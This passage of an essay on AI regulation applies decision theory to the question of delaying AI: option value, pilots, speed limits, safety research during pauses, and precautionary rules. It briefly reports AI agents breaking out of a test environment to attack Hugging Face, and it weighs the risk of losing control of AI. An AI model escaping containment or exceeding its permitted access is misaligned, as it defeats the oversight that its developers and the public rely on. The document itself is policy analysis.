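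Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the same theory in *The Value of Waiting* to argue against passing AI bills. In his account, the option belongs to regulators, who can act now or wait until they know more. He argues that a hurried law may regulate the wrong thing, and adds that the United States already has more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other federal documents, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

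This argument works well for harms that courts can put right afterwards. If a company's software wrongly overcharges its customers, a court can order refunds, whereas a badly written law may stay in force for years. The argument is much weaker for harms that nobody can put right. Congress can repeal a bad law, but a company can't recall model weights that strangers have copied. Rinehart says that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, which is true only if people detect the danger while they can still stop it. If he is right, that is also a reason to pass a reporting law now, since regulators can't detect much in companies that don't have to tell them anything.

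The next table compares what it would take to undo each choice with what might become permanent before anyone did.

| Choice | What it would take to undo | What might become permanent first |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules on how to build AI | A new law, or a new agency rule if the law allows one | Deaths that a delayed cure would have prevented |
| A duty to report to regulators | Repeal, with little lost | Trade secrets that leak |
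| No new AI law | A law passed in time | Harms that existing law can't stop |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws | Another act of Congress | Harms that state laws would have prevented |
| Publishing a dangerous model's weights | Deleting every copy, which nobody can do | Deaths or damage from misuse |

Reporting duties are the best option in the table, and Winter and Bullock's plan supports them, as does Rinehart's concern for detection. The table doesn't show whether governments should also restrict development now. That depends on whether they could act later. Rinehart wrote in February 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and anyone who argues for waiting until problems appear has to reconsider when they do.

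### When a delay is not an option

A delay has option value only if people can use it to make a better decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. In the worked example, waiting without learning is worth 10, so the government would do better to deploy.

Whoever waits must also be able to prevent the harm. Suppose two countries each have the technology from the worked example. If it is harmful, both suffer the full loss of 150 once either deploys it. If one country is certain to deploy now, the other can't avoid the harm by waiting. Its expected result is $40 - 30 = 10$ if it waits and 20 if it deploys too, so a government in that position isn't being reckless when it goes ahead.

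If both countries waited, each would get 40. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement to wait, since deploying alone would bring it only 20. But a country would gain by breaking the agreement if the first to deploy got an extra advantage worth more than 20, for example by becoming too powerful for the other to resist. Frelinger and Mueller think that belief in such an advantage could drive an all-out race. If governments hold that belief, an agreement to wait would need inspections and penalties strong enough to outweigh what they expect to gain by going first.

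## Judging whether delay teaches enough to be worth its cost

In the example of a government deciding whether to deploy a new technology, waiting was worth 40 and deploying at once was worth 20. That assumed a government that waits is certain to find out whether the technology is harmful. Suppose it finds out only with probability $q$, and otherwise reaches the second period knowing no more than before. Waiting is then worth

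$$40q + 10(1-q) = 10 + 30q$$

which beats deployment only if $q$ is above one third.

Delay may also cause losses that the example left out, such as the deaths of patients whom an earlier cure would have saved. If those losses total $c$, the government should wait only if $q$ is above $(10 + c)/30$. A loss of 10 raises that threshold to two thirds. If the loss is more than 20, the government shouldn't wait even for certain knowledge.

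The government could also run a pilot. Suppose it deploys to a tenth of users, earns a tenth of the first-period benefit, and learns for certain whether the technology is harmful. If it is, those users are stuck with it. The pilot is worth

$$1 + 0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 15 = 38$$

That is slightly worse than waiting if time alone would reveal the truth, but better if the chance of that is below 93%.

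A pilot's weak point is that its lessons may not apply at full scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares pilots, waiting and immediate deployment for companies that adopt AI. In the paper's model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills a company gains are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers company profits rather than danger to the public, but the same condition applies to both. A trial with a hundred honest users reveals little about how criminals would use a model, and a trial of a weak model may reveal little about a stronger one.

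### When better information favours caution

Expecting to learn more can be a reason to commit to either less or more today. The economist Larry Epstein showed this in 1980 and gave a condition for when each applies. It uses a curve that plots the effect of one more unit of commitment today on the value of the future against what people might believe by then. If the curve is concave (bends downwards), better information favours committing less now, and if it is convex, committing more. If it is neither, the answer can go either way.

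The example meets Epstein's condition for caution. Let $p$ be the chance of harm that the government believes in by the second period. If $p$ is below 25%, the government will deploy to everyone anyway, so having deployed early makes no difference. If $p$ is above 25%, it would rather not deploy, and early deployment leaves it with a loss it can't escape. The later effect of deploying early is therefore

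$$\min(0,\ 50 - 200p)$$

which is flat and then falls. A government that will learn nothing still believes 20% in the second period, so early deployment costs it nothing later and it keeps the first-period gain of 10. A government that will learn the truth has a 20% chance of ending up at $p = 1$, where the effect is −150. That produces the expected loss of 30 that made waiting the better choice.

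Prevention can be irreversible too, as when countries buy equipment to cut emissions. Charles Kolstad pointed out in the 1990s that the prospect of learning more can therefore be a reason to buy less of it now. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found in 1997 that Epstein's condition fails even in simple models of global warming. A pause in AI development can also have irreversible effects, since a country that gives up its lead over a rival may never regain it.

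Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked in 2000 whether the prospect of scientific progress justifies precaution even without irreversibility. In their model, people consume something that may prove harmful, and the damage grows with total consumption. Expecting to learn more about the harm has two opposite effects on how much they consume now. They can adjust later, so they have less need to hold back now. But they will also take more risk after good news, which makes their future more variable, and prudent people consume less now when their future is more variable.

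For a standard family of utility functions $u$, the second effect wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk:

$$-\frac{u'''}{u''} > 2\left(-\frac{u''}{u'}\right)$$

If relative risk aversion is a constant $\gamma$, the prospect of better science justifies more precaution today only if $\gamma$ is below 1. Economists usually assume that it is 1 or more, so in this model that prospect would usually justify less precaution. Uncertainty by itself is therefore a poor argument for delay. Advocates of waiting need to show that the harm would be hard to reverse, and that waiting would keep more options open than it closed.

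### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model industries that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back. They assume that society learns about this risk as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the new technology. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster seems.

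Their example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is on its way. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, leaves half of the industries using the new technology stuck with it, and does damage worth one to five times an industry's output. After 20 quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. These are the rates of adoption that their formula recommends:

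| Growth of the new technology | Industries using it after 20 years | After 40 years | Time until all use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 3% | 78% | 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | 5% | 30% | 59 years |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Surprisingly, a more capable technology should take longer to spread. One reason is that it does more damage if it goes wrong. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, later years' benefits are worth nearly as much as this year's, so a short delay loses little.

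This result is less relevant to an intelligence explosion than it looks. The model works only if the technology grows more slowly than the 4% annual discount rate, because otherwise its total value would be infinite. In the model, the technology also improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it. If AI developers need customers' money and data to make progress, slower adoption would also delay the improvements.

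### Learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that people discover many harms only by using a technology. In his model, if a technology is harmful, people find out with a probability equal to the share of the economy that adopts it. The table compares what a planner should do in the first period with what the planner would do if learning were impossible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology on today's evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

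| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
| In a laboratory, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists don't change |

The same assumption can be applied to the government's example. If it deploys to a share $x$ of users and can't withdraw, the value is

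$$10x + 40 - 30(1-x) - 30x^2 = 10 + 40x - 30x^2$$

The 40 is the expected benefit if the technology is safe. The next term is the expected loss if nobody notices the harm and the government then deploys to everyone, and the last is the expected loss if people notice but the first users are stuck. The best choice is to deploy to two thirds of users, which is worth 23.3. A pilot with a tenth of users is worth only 13.7, less than deploying to everyone at once. The same pilot was worth 38 when it was certain to reveal whether the technology was safe, so its value depends heavily on how much people can learn from a small trial.

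Gans's result for pessimists is uncomfortable because it can justify a government exposing most of its people to a technology it considers a bad bet, in order to learn from them. If the chance of harm is 32%, deploying to everyone is worth −4, and a government that could learn nothing should never deploy. But deploying to about 60% of users is worth 3.5, because the government might find out that the technology is safe enough for everyone.

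Both kinds of learning occur, and which one matters more depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for drugs because the test resembles later use, but they work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which may make students lazier at first but could later give them a personal tutor. A short trial would detect only the first effect.

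Learning by doing is a bad way to find out about catastrophes, because people can use what they learn only if they survive. Gans's argument is strong for lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are his main concerns. The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case because it began in what OpenAI thought was a laboratory, and some tests of capable AI carry part of the risk of using it.

Learning by doing also teaches people only about the designs they use. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans notes that the American navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private power companies followed. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer, but they fell behind. If a dominant AI design turned out to be dangerous, developers might likewise know too little about the alternatives to switch quickly.

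### Capping how fast a technology can grow

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in a model where a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager than society to go ahead, because it bears only part of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how eager it is.

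Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit:

1. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it ran the company itself.
2. It makes that level the legal maximum for that date.
3. It decides how far to raise the maximum as evidence arrives from use and from the passage of time.
4. The company is free to go more slowly.

Under Gans's assumption, the cap in the example would be two thirds of users in the first period. It would then rise to all users if no harm appeared and stay at two thirds if it did.

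They prove that no other rule gives society a better guarantee in the worst case, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than follow its own plan. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap so that it can still stop if bad news arrives. This helps society too, because a company that is too eager would give up growth only for a good reason. They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

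The proof doesn't establish how high the cap should be, and a regulator with poor judgement would set it badly. The proof covers one company with no rivals, and the rule that does best in the worst case may not do best on average. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has grown and enforce the cap. Even so, it is a good argument for caps that are adjusted as evidence comes in, rather than permanent bans or fixed limits.

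### Using the delay to make AI safer

Delay can make a technology safer as well as show whether it is safe. In the government's example, suppose research during the wait removes a share $s$ of the chance of harm but teaches the government nothing else. Waiting is then worth $10 + 40s$, so it is better than deploying immediately if the research removes more than a quarter of the chance of harm.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive safety research has to be for a government to keep two promises. One is a limit on the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The other is a limit on how late development can run, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, 18 months pass between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything,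 with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan limits the combined risk from three companies to a rate of about 4.9% a month and the delay to a year. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times.
2. With all of a developer's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
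3. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the year of delay.
4. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety, then follow their original path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development that would have used half the computing power uses an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers get no service from the developers' AI for 30 months and lose 13% of its value over five years.

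Safety research done early protects every later model, but we may learn more from research on stronger models. If research productivity stays constant and the knowledge stays useful, a year-long pause works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%. If productivity triples over time and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months, but waiting until then instead of pausing at the start only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

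Taking longer over the same progress can also increase the risk unless people use the time well, because each month that a dangerous model is running adds another chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, limiting the share of computing power used for development would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and Gan calls the numbers judgements rather than estimates. Many forecasters also put the risk far below 75%. The more robust conclusion is that a government can't honestly promise both low risk and a short delay unless it has evidence that safety research works. A monthly limit also allows more risk than it seems to, because AI that stayed exactly at Gan's limit for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

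### What delay costs

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Only the deaths that faster progress would have prevented count against delay. If AI would cut deaths by a tenth, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths, and if it would end ageing, the number would be several times higher. It also matters what governments delay. During a pause in training more powerful general models, scientists could still use existing ones to look for drugs.

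Delay can also cause a lasting loss of output. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the higher figure for AI's addition to annual growth is 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, starting a year later would leave output about 1.8% lower in every later year, or roughly $2 trillion a year for a world economy of today's size. The loss would be smaller if the technology kept improving during the delay, because people would start with a better version.

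Rivals make delay less useful and increase its downsides. Waiting was worth only 10 to a government whose rival was certain to deploy. If the rival deploys in the first period with probability $r$, waiting is worth $40 - 30r$, so it is better than deploying only if $r$ is below two thirds. A long delay could also let the rival take the lead. Gan's deadline comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped advancing.

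### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Suppose AI raises consumption at a rate $g$ and carries a yearly extinction risk $\delta$. After $T$ years, people stop using it and keep what they have gained. They want to maximise

$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

where $c_0$ is consumption today and $u$ is the value of a year of life at a given level of consumption. They should stop when

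$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

Suppose a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and the extinction risk is 1% a year. People should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, their relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

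| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists commonly use all three values of $\gamma$, yet under the first, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable, and under the last, only one in fifty. The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. It is already worth six, so they should never start.

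The total risk worth taking becomes much larger when Jones allows AI to reduce mortality as well, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. In the basic model, pausing has no benefit because the danger stays the same however long people wait. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds safety progress during a pause. The original results contained a coding error, and pausing is the better choice in some cases under the corrected code.

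### Whose lives count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concludes that people who value possible future lives should care far more about safety than speed, even though it estimates that each century of delay in settling nearby galaxies forgoes about $10^{38}$ such lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

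The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now, and its conclusion is very different. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if the risk $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true of any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

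That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, people have to weigh the falling risk of a launch against the risk of dying before it. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, $m_1$ the rate after it, and $k$ the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. People should launch when that risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{k + m_0}$$

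With Bostrom's life expectancies, this gives the following waiting times:

| Launch risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years |

When safety progress is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching an AI system now can be the better choice, whereas fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough. Bostrom suggests that developers should often move quickly until they have a capable system, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

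The 97% figure depends on valuing every year of life equally. At a risk of 96%, people would be trading 40 years of life for a 4% chance of 1,400 years. Few would accept, even though their life expectancy would rise to 56 years. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 83%, and if people discounted future years by 3% a year, it would fall to 44%. Bostrom's more detailed models include both discounting and the declining value of extra years, and high risks are still often worth accepting in them.

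In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper predicts that people will quote its calculation in favour of speed even though it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. The paper's exclusion of future generations is a serious omission, but Bostrom openly acknowledges it and says that other factors matter.

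Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes humanity's survival as the goal. Individual deaths then don't affect the calculation, and the only danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year, and the risk from launching AGI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity should then wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is just under 1%. People who cared only about those alive today would wait nine years and launch at a risk of 19%.

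The people who make the decision may be even less patient. A leader with 15 years left to live, who cared only about personal survival, would wait two and a half years and launch at a risk of 38%. Binder warns that selfish actors would take bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques might not always make people safer. If a technique cut the launch risk from 50% to 35%, that leader would launch immediately.

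## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

Binder's model starts from a 50% launch risk, and every other calculation of how long to wait needs an estimate of the same kind. People who study AI disagree enormously about the risk. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The AI Futures Project put the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. That outcome is broader than extinction, which probably explains some of the gap but not all of it.

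People who disagree only moderately about each step of an argument can reach very different overall probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks this argument into four claims that must all be true: current techniques can produce superintelligence, its goals would not protect human survival, it could overpower us, and the first lethal failure would be final. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets an overall probability of 66%, while someone who gives each 50% gets 6%.

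Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve the dispute, because different averaging methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose a government trusts two groups of advisers equally, and one puts the chance of harm at 3% while the other puts it at 75%. The ordinary average is 39%, but the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 23%. If the government would deploy a technology at any risk below 30%, it would deploy this one using the second method but not the first.

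*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments not to wait for experts to agree, since the disagreement may last until events prove one side right. In 1921, the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight independently distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each is. Sunstein argues in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* that such uncertainty is real and may affect some of the problems AI raises.

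### Expected value, worst case and least regret

Suppose the government is deciding whether to deploy a technology and can learn nothing by waiting. Deploying earns 60 if the technology is safe and loses 140 if it is harmful.

| Choice | If safe | If harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 60 | −140 | −140 | 140 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

If one option were at least as good as the other in both columns and better in one, we could choose it without knowing the probabilities. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the fundamentally hard part of decisions under uncertainty is choosing when no option has that advantage.

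With a chance of harm $p$, the expected value of deploying is

$$60(1-p) - 140p = 60 - 200p$$

which is positive if $p$ is below 0.3. Expected value takes account of every outcome and how likely it is. But it treats a 20% chance that scientists measured in thousands of trials exactly like a 20% chance that somebody guessed.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Under this rule, the technology should never be deployed, because 0 is better than −140. The choice would be the same if a safe technology earned 60 million and the chance of harm were one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that nobody could live by this rule. In his example, someone with a dull job in New York would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago if taking it meant flying there, because the plane might crash.

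The least-regret rule, or minimax regret, compares each result with the best one the government could have had, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the government deploys a harmful technology, it ends up 140 worse off than if it had abstained. If it rejects a safe one, it misses out on 60. The rule therefore also favours never deploying, but unlike the worst-case rule, it counts lost benefits. If a safe technology earned 150, the least-regret rule would recommend deploying it.

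In a choice like this one, the least-regret rule always gives the same answer as maximizing expected value with a 50% chance of harm. A government that adopts the rule to avoid choosing a probability therefore acts as if it had chosen a fairly high one. If the government can deploy to only a share of users, and gains and losses scale with that share, then under the rule it would deploy to 30% of them, which limits the largest regret to 42.

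Adding an option can also change the least-regret rule's recommendation, even if the rule wouldn't choose that option. Suppose the government were given the option to deploy without safeguards, which would earn 170 if the technology were safe and lose 400 if it were harmful. The largest regret from never deploying would rise to 170, while the largest regret from ordinary deployment would stay at 140, so the rule would switch to ordinary deployment.

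Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the least-regret rule to a regulator who has to divide a developer's computing power among customers, safety research and work on stronger models. The regulator must fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, so Gan tests 13 possibilities. In each of the ten where safety research doesn't also make models more capable, the chance of catastrophe under the least-regret division is within 0.28 percentage points of the chance under the best fixed division Gan tested.

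An option can have low regret and still be very risky. In one case, the danger continues after development ends, and the chosen division leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The regret is small only because the alternatives are almost as bad. A regulator who looked only at regret would miss the more important conclusion that none of the options is acceptable.

### Forms of the precautionary principle

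German officials were basing environmental policy on a forerunner of the precautionary principle by the mid-1970s, and versions of the principle now appear in many treaties and declarations. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes three versions that differ greatly in what they require.

| Version | What it asks for | What it means for the government's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | If damage could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | It may restrict the technology but doesn't have to |
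| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Activities should not go ahead while people don't fully understand their potential harms | It should not deploy |
| Wingspread Declaration (1998) | Precautions should come before full scientific proof of cause and effect, and those who propose an activity bear the burden of proof | It should not deploy until the developer has made its case |

Under the Rio version, a company can't defeat a safety rule merely by pointing out that the science is unsettled. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak versions like this quite sensible. But they give officials little guidance, and the word "cost-effective" means that somebody still has to compare costs and benefits.

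The effect of shifting the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. If a developer has to show that the chance of harm is below 30%, the government reaches the same decision as it would by expected value, but the developer has to produce the evidence. If the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%, the government will reject technologies with an expected value of almost 58. If the developer has to prove that harm is impossible, the government will reject every technology.

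In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) wants developers of artificial general intelligence to bear this burden, though he does not call for a ban. He argues that intelligence has not proved its value for long-term survival. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while our species has existed for about 300,000 years and has already built nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence, as Klotz partly concedes, because we have only one generally intelligent species to study and most unintelligent species have died out. A simpler reason to place the burden on developers is that they know the most about their systems and are best able to test them.

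Klotz describes a wording close to Rio's as the strongest form of the principle, but Sunstein treats Rio as a weak form. People who support "the precautionary principle" may therefore want very different laws.

The principle doesn't always avoid the need for probabilities. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), which discusses the legal status of AI systems, lists three conditions for using it:

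1. Scientists are uncertain about a potential harm.
2. The harm would be serious or irreversible.
3. Doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate measures.

Officials can check the first two without agreeing on a probability, but the third requires them to compare the risks that experts dispute. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the debate over whether AI systems can suffer. The principle in that debate is to take precautions once the probability of sentience is high enough. Nobody can apply it confidently if they can't say with confidence whether a system is above that threshold.

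### Whether the strong form forbids every option

Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no direction, because every option carries risks. Strict testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market, but it also keeps good ones from patients who need them. If the payoff of 60 from a safe technology consists of lives saved, never deploying it also threatens serious and irreversible harm, so the principle would forbid the government both to deploy it and to abstain.

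He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, which makes it easy to overlook patients who die because nobody has discovered a cure. They also trust nature more than new machines, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to how likely a danger is, and forget that regulation has side effects.

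These biases don't show that people are too cautious about AI. Nobody has seen an AI system destroy a civilisation, so the danger may come to mind less easily than it should. Sunstein's logical point is stronger than his psychological one. It defeats any rule that treats the mere possibility of harm as a reason for prohibition, but not rules that specify how bad the harm must be and what evidence is enough.

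People may understand one option much better than another, which is a reason to treat them differently. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin made this argument in 2013, and *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) develops it further. If one choice depends heavily on "unknown unknowns" and most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only the known risks will make that choice look better than it is.

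A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. At a 20% chance of harm, deploying is worth 20. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of an outcome that isn't in the table, in which deploying turns out worse than abstaining by $L$. The government should then abstain if

$$0.1L > 0.9 \times 20$$

which means if $L$ is above 180. That isn't much worse than the 140 already in the table. But nobody can observe $L$, and surprises from a technology that might cure diseases could be pleasant too. The argument is a good reason for a margin of safety, though it can't determine how large the margin should be.

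### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to the charge of paralysis in 2006 by limiting the worst-case rule to a few situations. He took three conditions from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and added a fourth:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
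3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

These conditions exclude Harsanyi's traveller, who knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job. The fourth condition stops people from forbidding an activity just because they can imagine it causing a disaster.

Advanced AI arguably meets the first and third conditions. Experts disagree about the fourth, but evidence that AI systems can break out of their test environments makes loss of control hard to dismiss as fantasy. The second condition is the most contentious. Someone with a comfortable life might care little about getting richer, but a patient with a fatal disease cares very much about a cure. The worst-case rule is therefore easier to defend for AI that would mostly raise incomes than for AI that would mostly save lives.

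Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the worst-case rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but accepts it under four conditions. These include cases where the worst outcomes are so bad and so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also recommend eliminating them, and cases of Knightian uncertainty, where regulators cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. He adds that regulators should be careful about applying the rule when a technology has an unknown chance of producing enormous gains, which many people expect from AI.

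Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which involves two tests. The consistency test requires that a version of the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends. The efficiency test requires people to choose the least costly precaution that passes the first test.

In the government's choice, a rule against any option that might cause a loss of 50 or more would forbid both deploying, which might lose 140, and abstaining, which might sacrifice 60. Steel would reject this rule as inconsistent because it forbids both. He could accept a rule that applied only to losses above 100, which would forbid deploying but allow abstaining.

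Limiting the principle to harms above a threshold answers the objection that every version of it is paralysing, but it lets people move the threshold until they get the result they want. A rule against anything that might kill millions could forbid both a long delay in AI development and a reckless launch. A rule against anything that might cause human extinction would probably allow the delay, unless the delay raised the danger from pandemics or war. People should justify the threshold independently and settle it before they see which option it favours.

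Sunstein has also proposed two narrower principles, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for the option of preventing it later. The second applies to catastrophes and calls for special precautions against the worst cases, whether or not people can preserve such an option.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for the second principle. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. And officials sometimes face uncertainty rather than measurable risk. The first two reasons concern mistakes in how people apply expected value, so someone who rejects worst-case reasoning can still accept them.

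### A minimum to preserve

In 1952, the resource economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for renewable resources such as soil, forests and wildlife. The standard is to keep enough of a resource to stay out of the critical zone, where halting and reversing its decline would become uneconomical. For an animal species, this means keeping enough habitat and breeding animals for it to survive. Richard Bishop added in 1978 that society should keep to the standard unless the cost is unacceptably large.

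The standard makes preservation the default, so nobody has to put a price on the last tigers before protecting them. But somebody still has to decide when preservation costs too much, and the standard doesn't help with that.

Bishop originally defended the standard with worst-case reasoning, but in 1991 he and Richard Ready showed that such reasoning can also support extinction. Suppose saving a rare plant costs 5, and a disease does damage of 100 unless the plant cures it. If the disease might appear in future and the plant would cure it, the worst result is −5 with the plant and −100 without it, so worst-case reasoning supports saving the plant. If people already have the disease and the plant might not cure it, the worst result is −105 with the plant and −100 without it, so the same reasoning supports letting the plant die out.

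The standard therefore needs a different defence, such as a duty to later generations. It is most useful where people can measure what they need to keep. An automated economy could leave the shallow coal in the ground, for example, if it accepted somewhat slower growth. The standard is harder to apply to human control over AI because nobody knows how many skilled people or working institutions would be enough to maintain it, whereas a biologist can estimate how many breeding animals a species needs.

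### When extreme losses swamp the average

Maximizing expected value can itself lead to extreme caution. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made an argument about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. He asked how much people should sacrifice today to have a little more in a future that might be catastrophically poor. An extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones, so the worst futures strongly affect the answer.

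Suppose relative risk aversion is 2, so each halving of income makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds $4/10$ as much to the expected value of a future dollar, and the total is finite. If it is a third as likely, it adds $4/3$ as much, and the total grows without limit.

Weitzman showed that when people learn about a danger from limited data, the probabilities they assign to worse and worse outcomes can fall too slowly for the expected loss to be finite. Taken literally, his theorem implies that they should give up almost everything they have today. He avoided this conclusion by capping how bad the worst outcome could be, but the right amount of precaution then depends heavily on the cap, and there is little evidence for where to set it.

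William Nordhaus objected that the theorem requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, people would pay almost anything to remove the tiniest chance of an asteroid impact that left them with nothing, but they don't. The theorem also applies poorly to extinction, because a dollar saved for the future is worthless if nobody is left to spend it.

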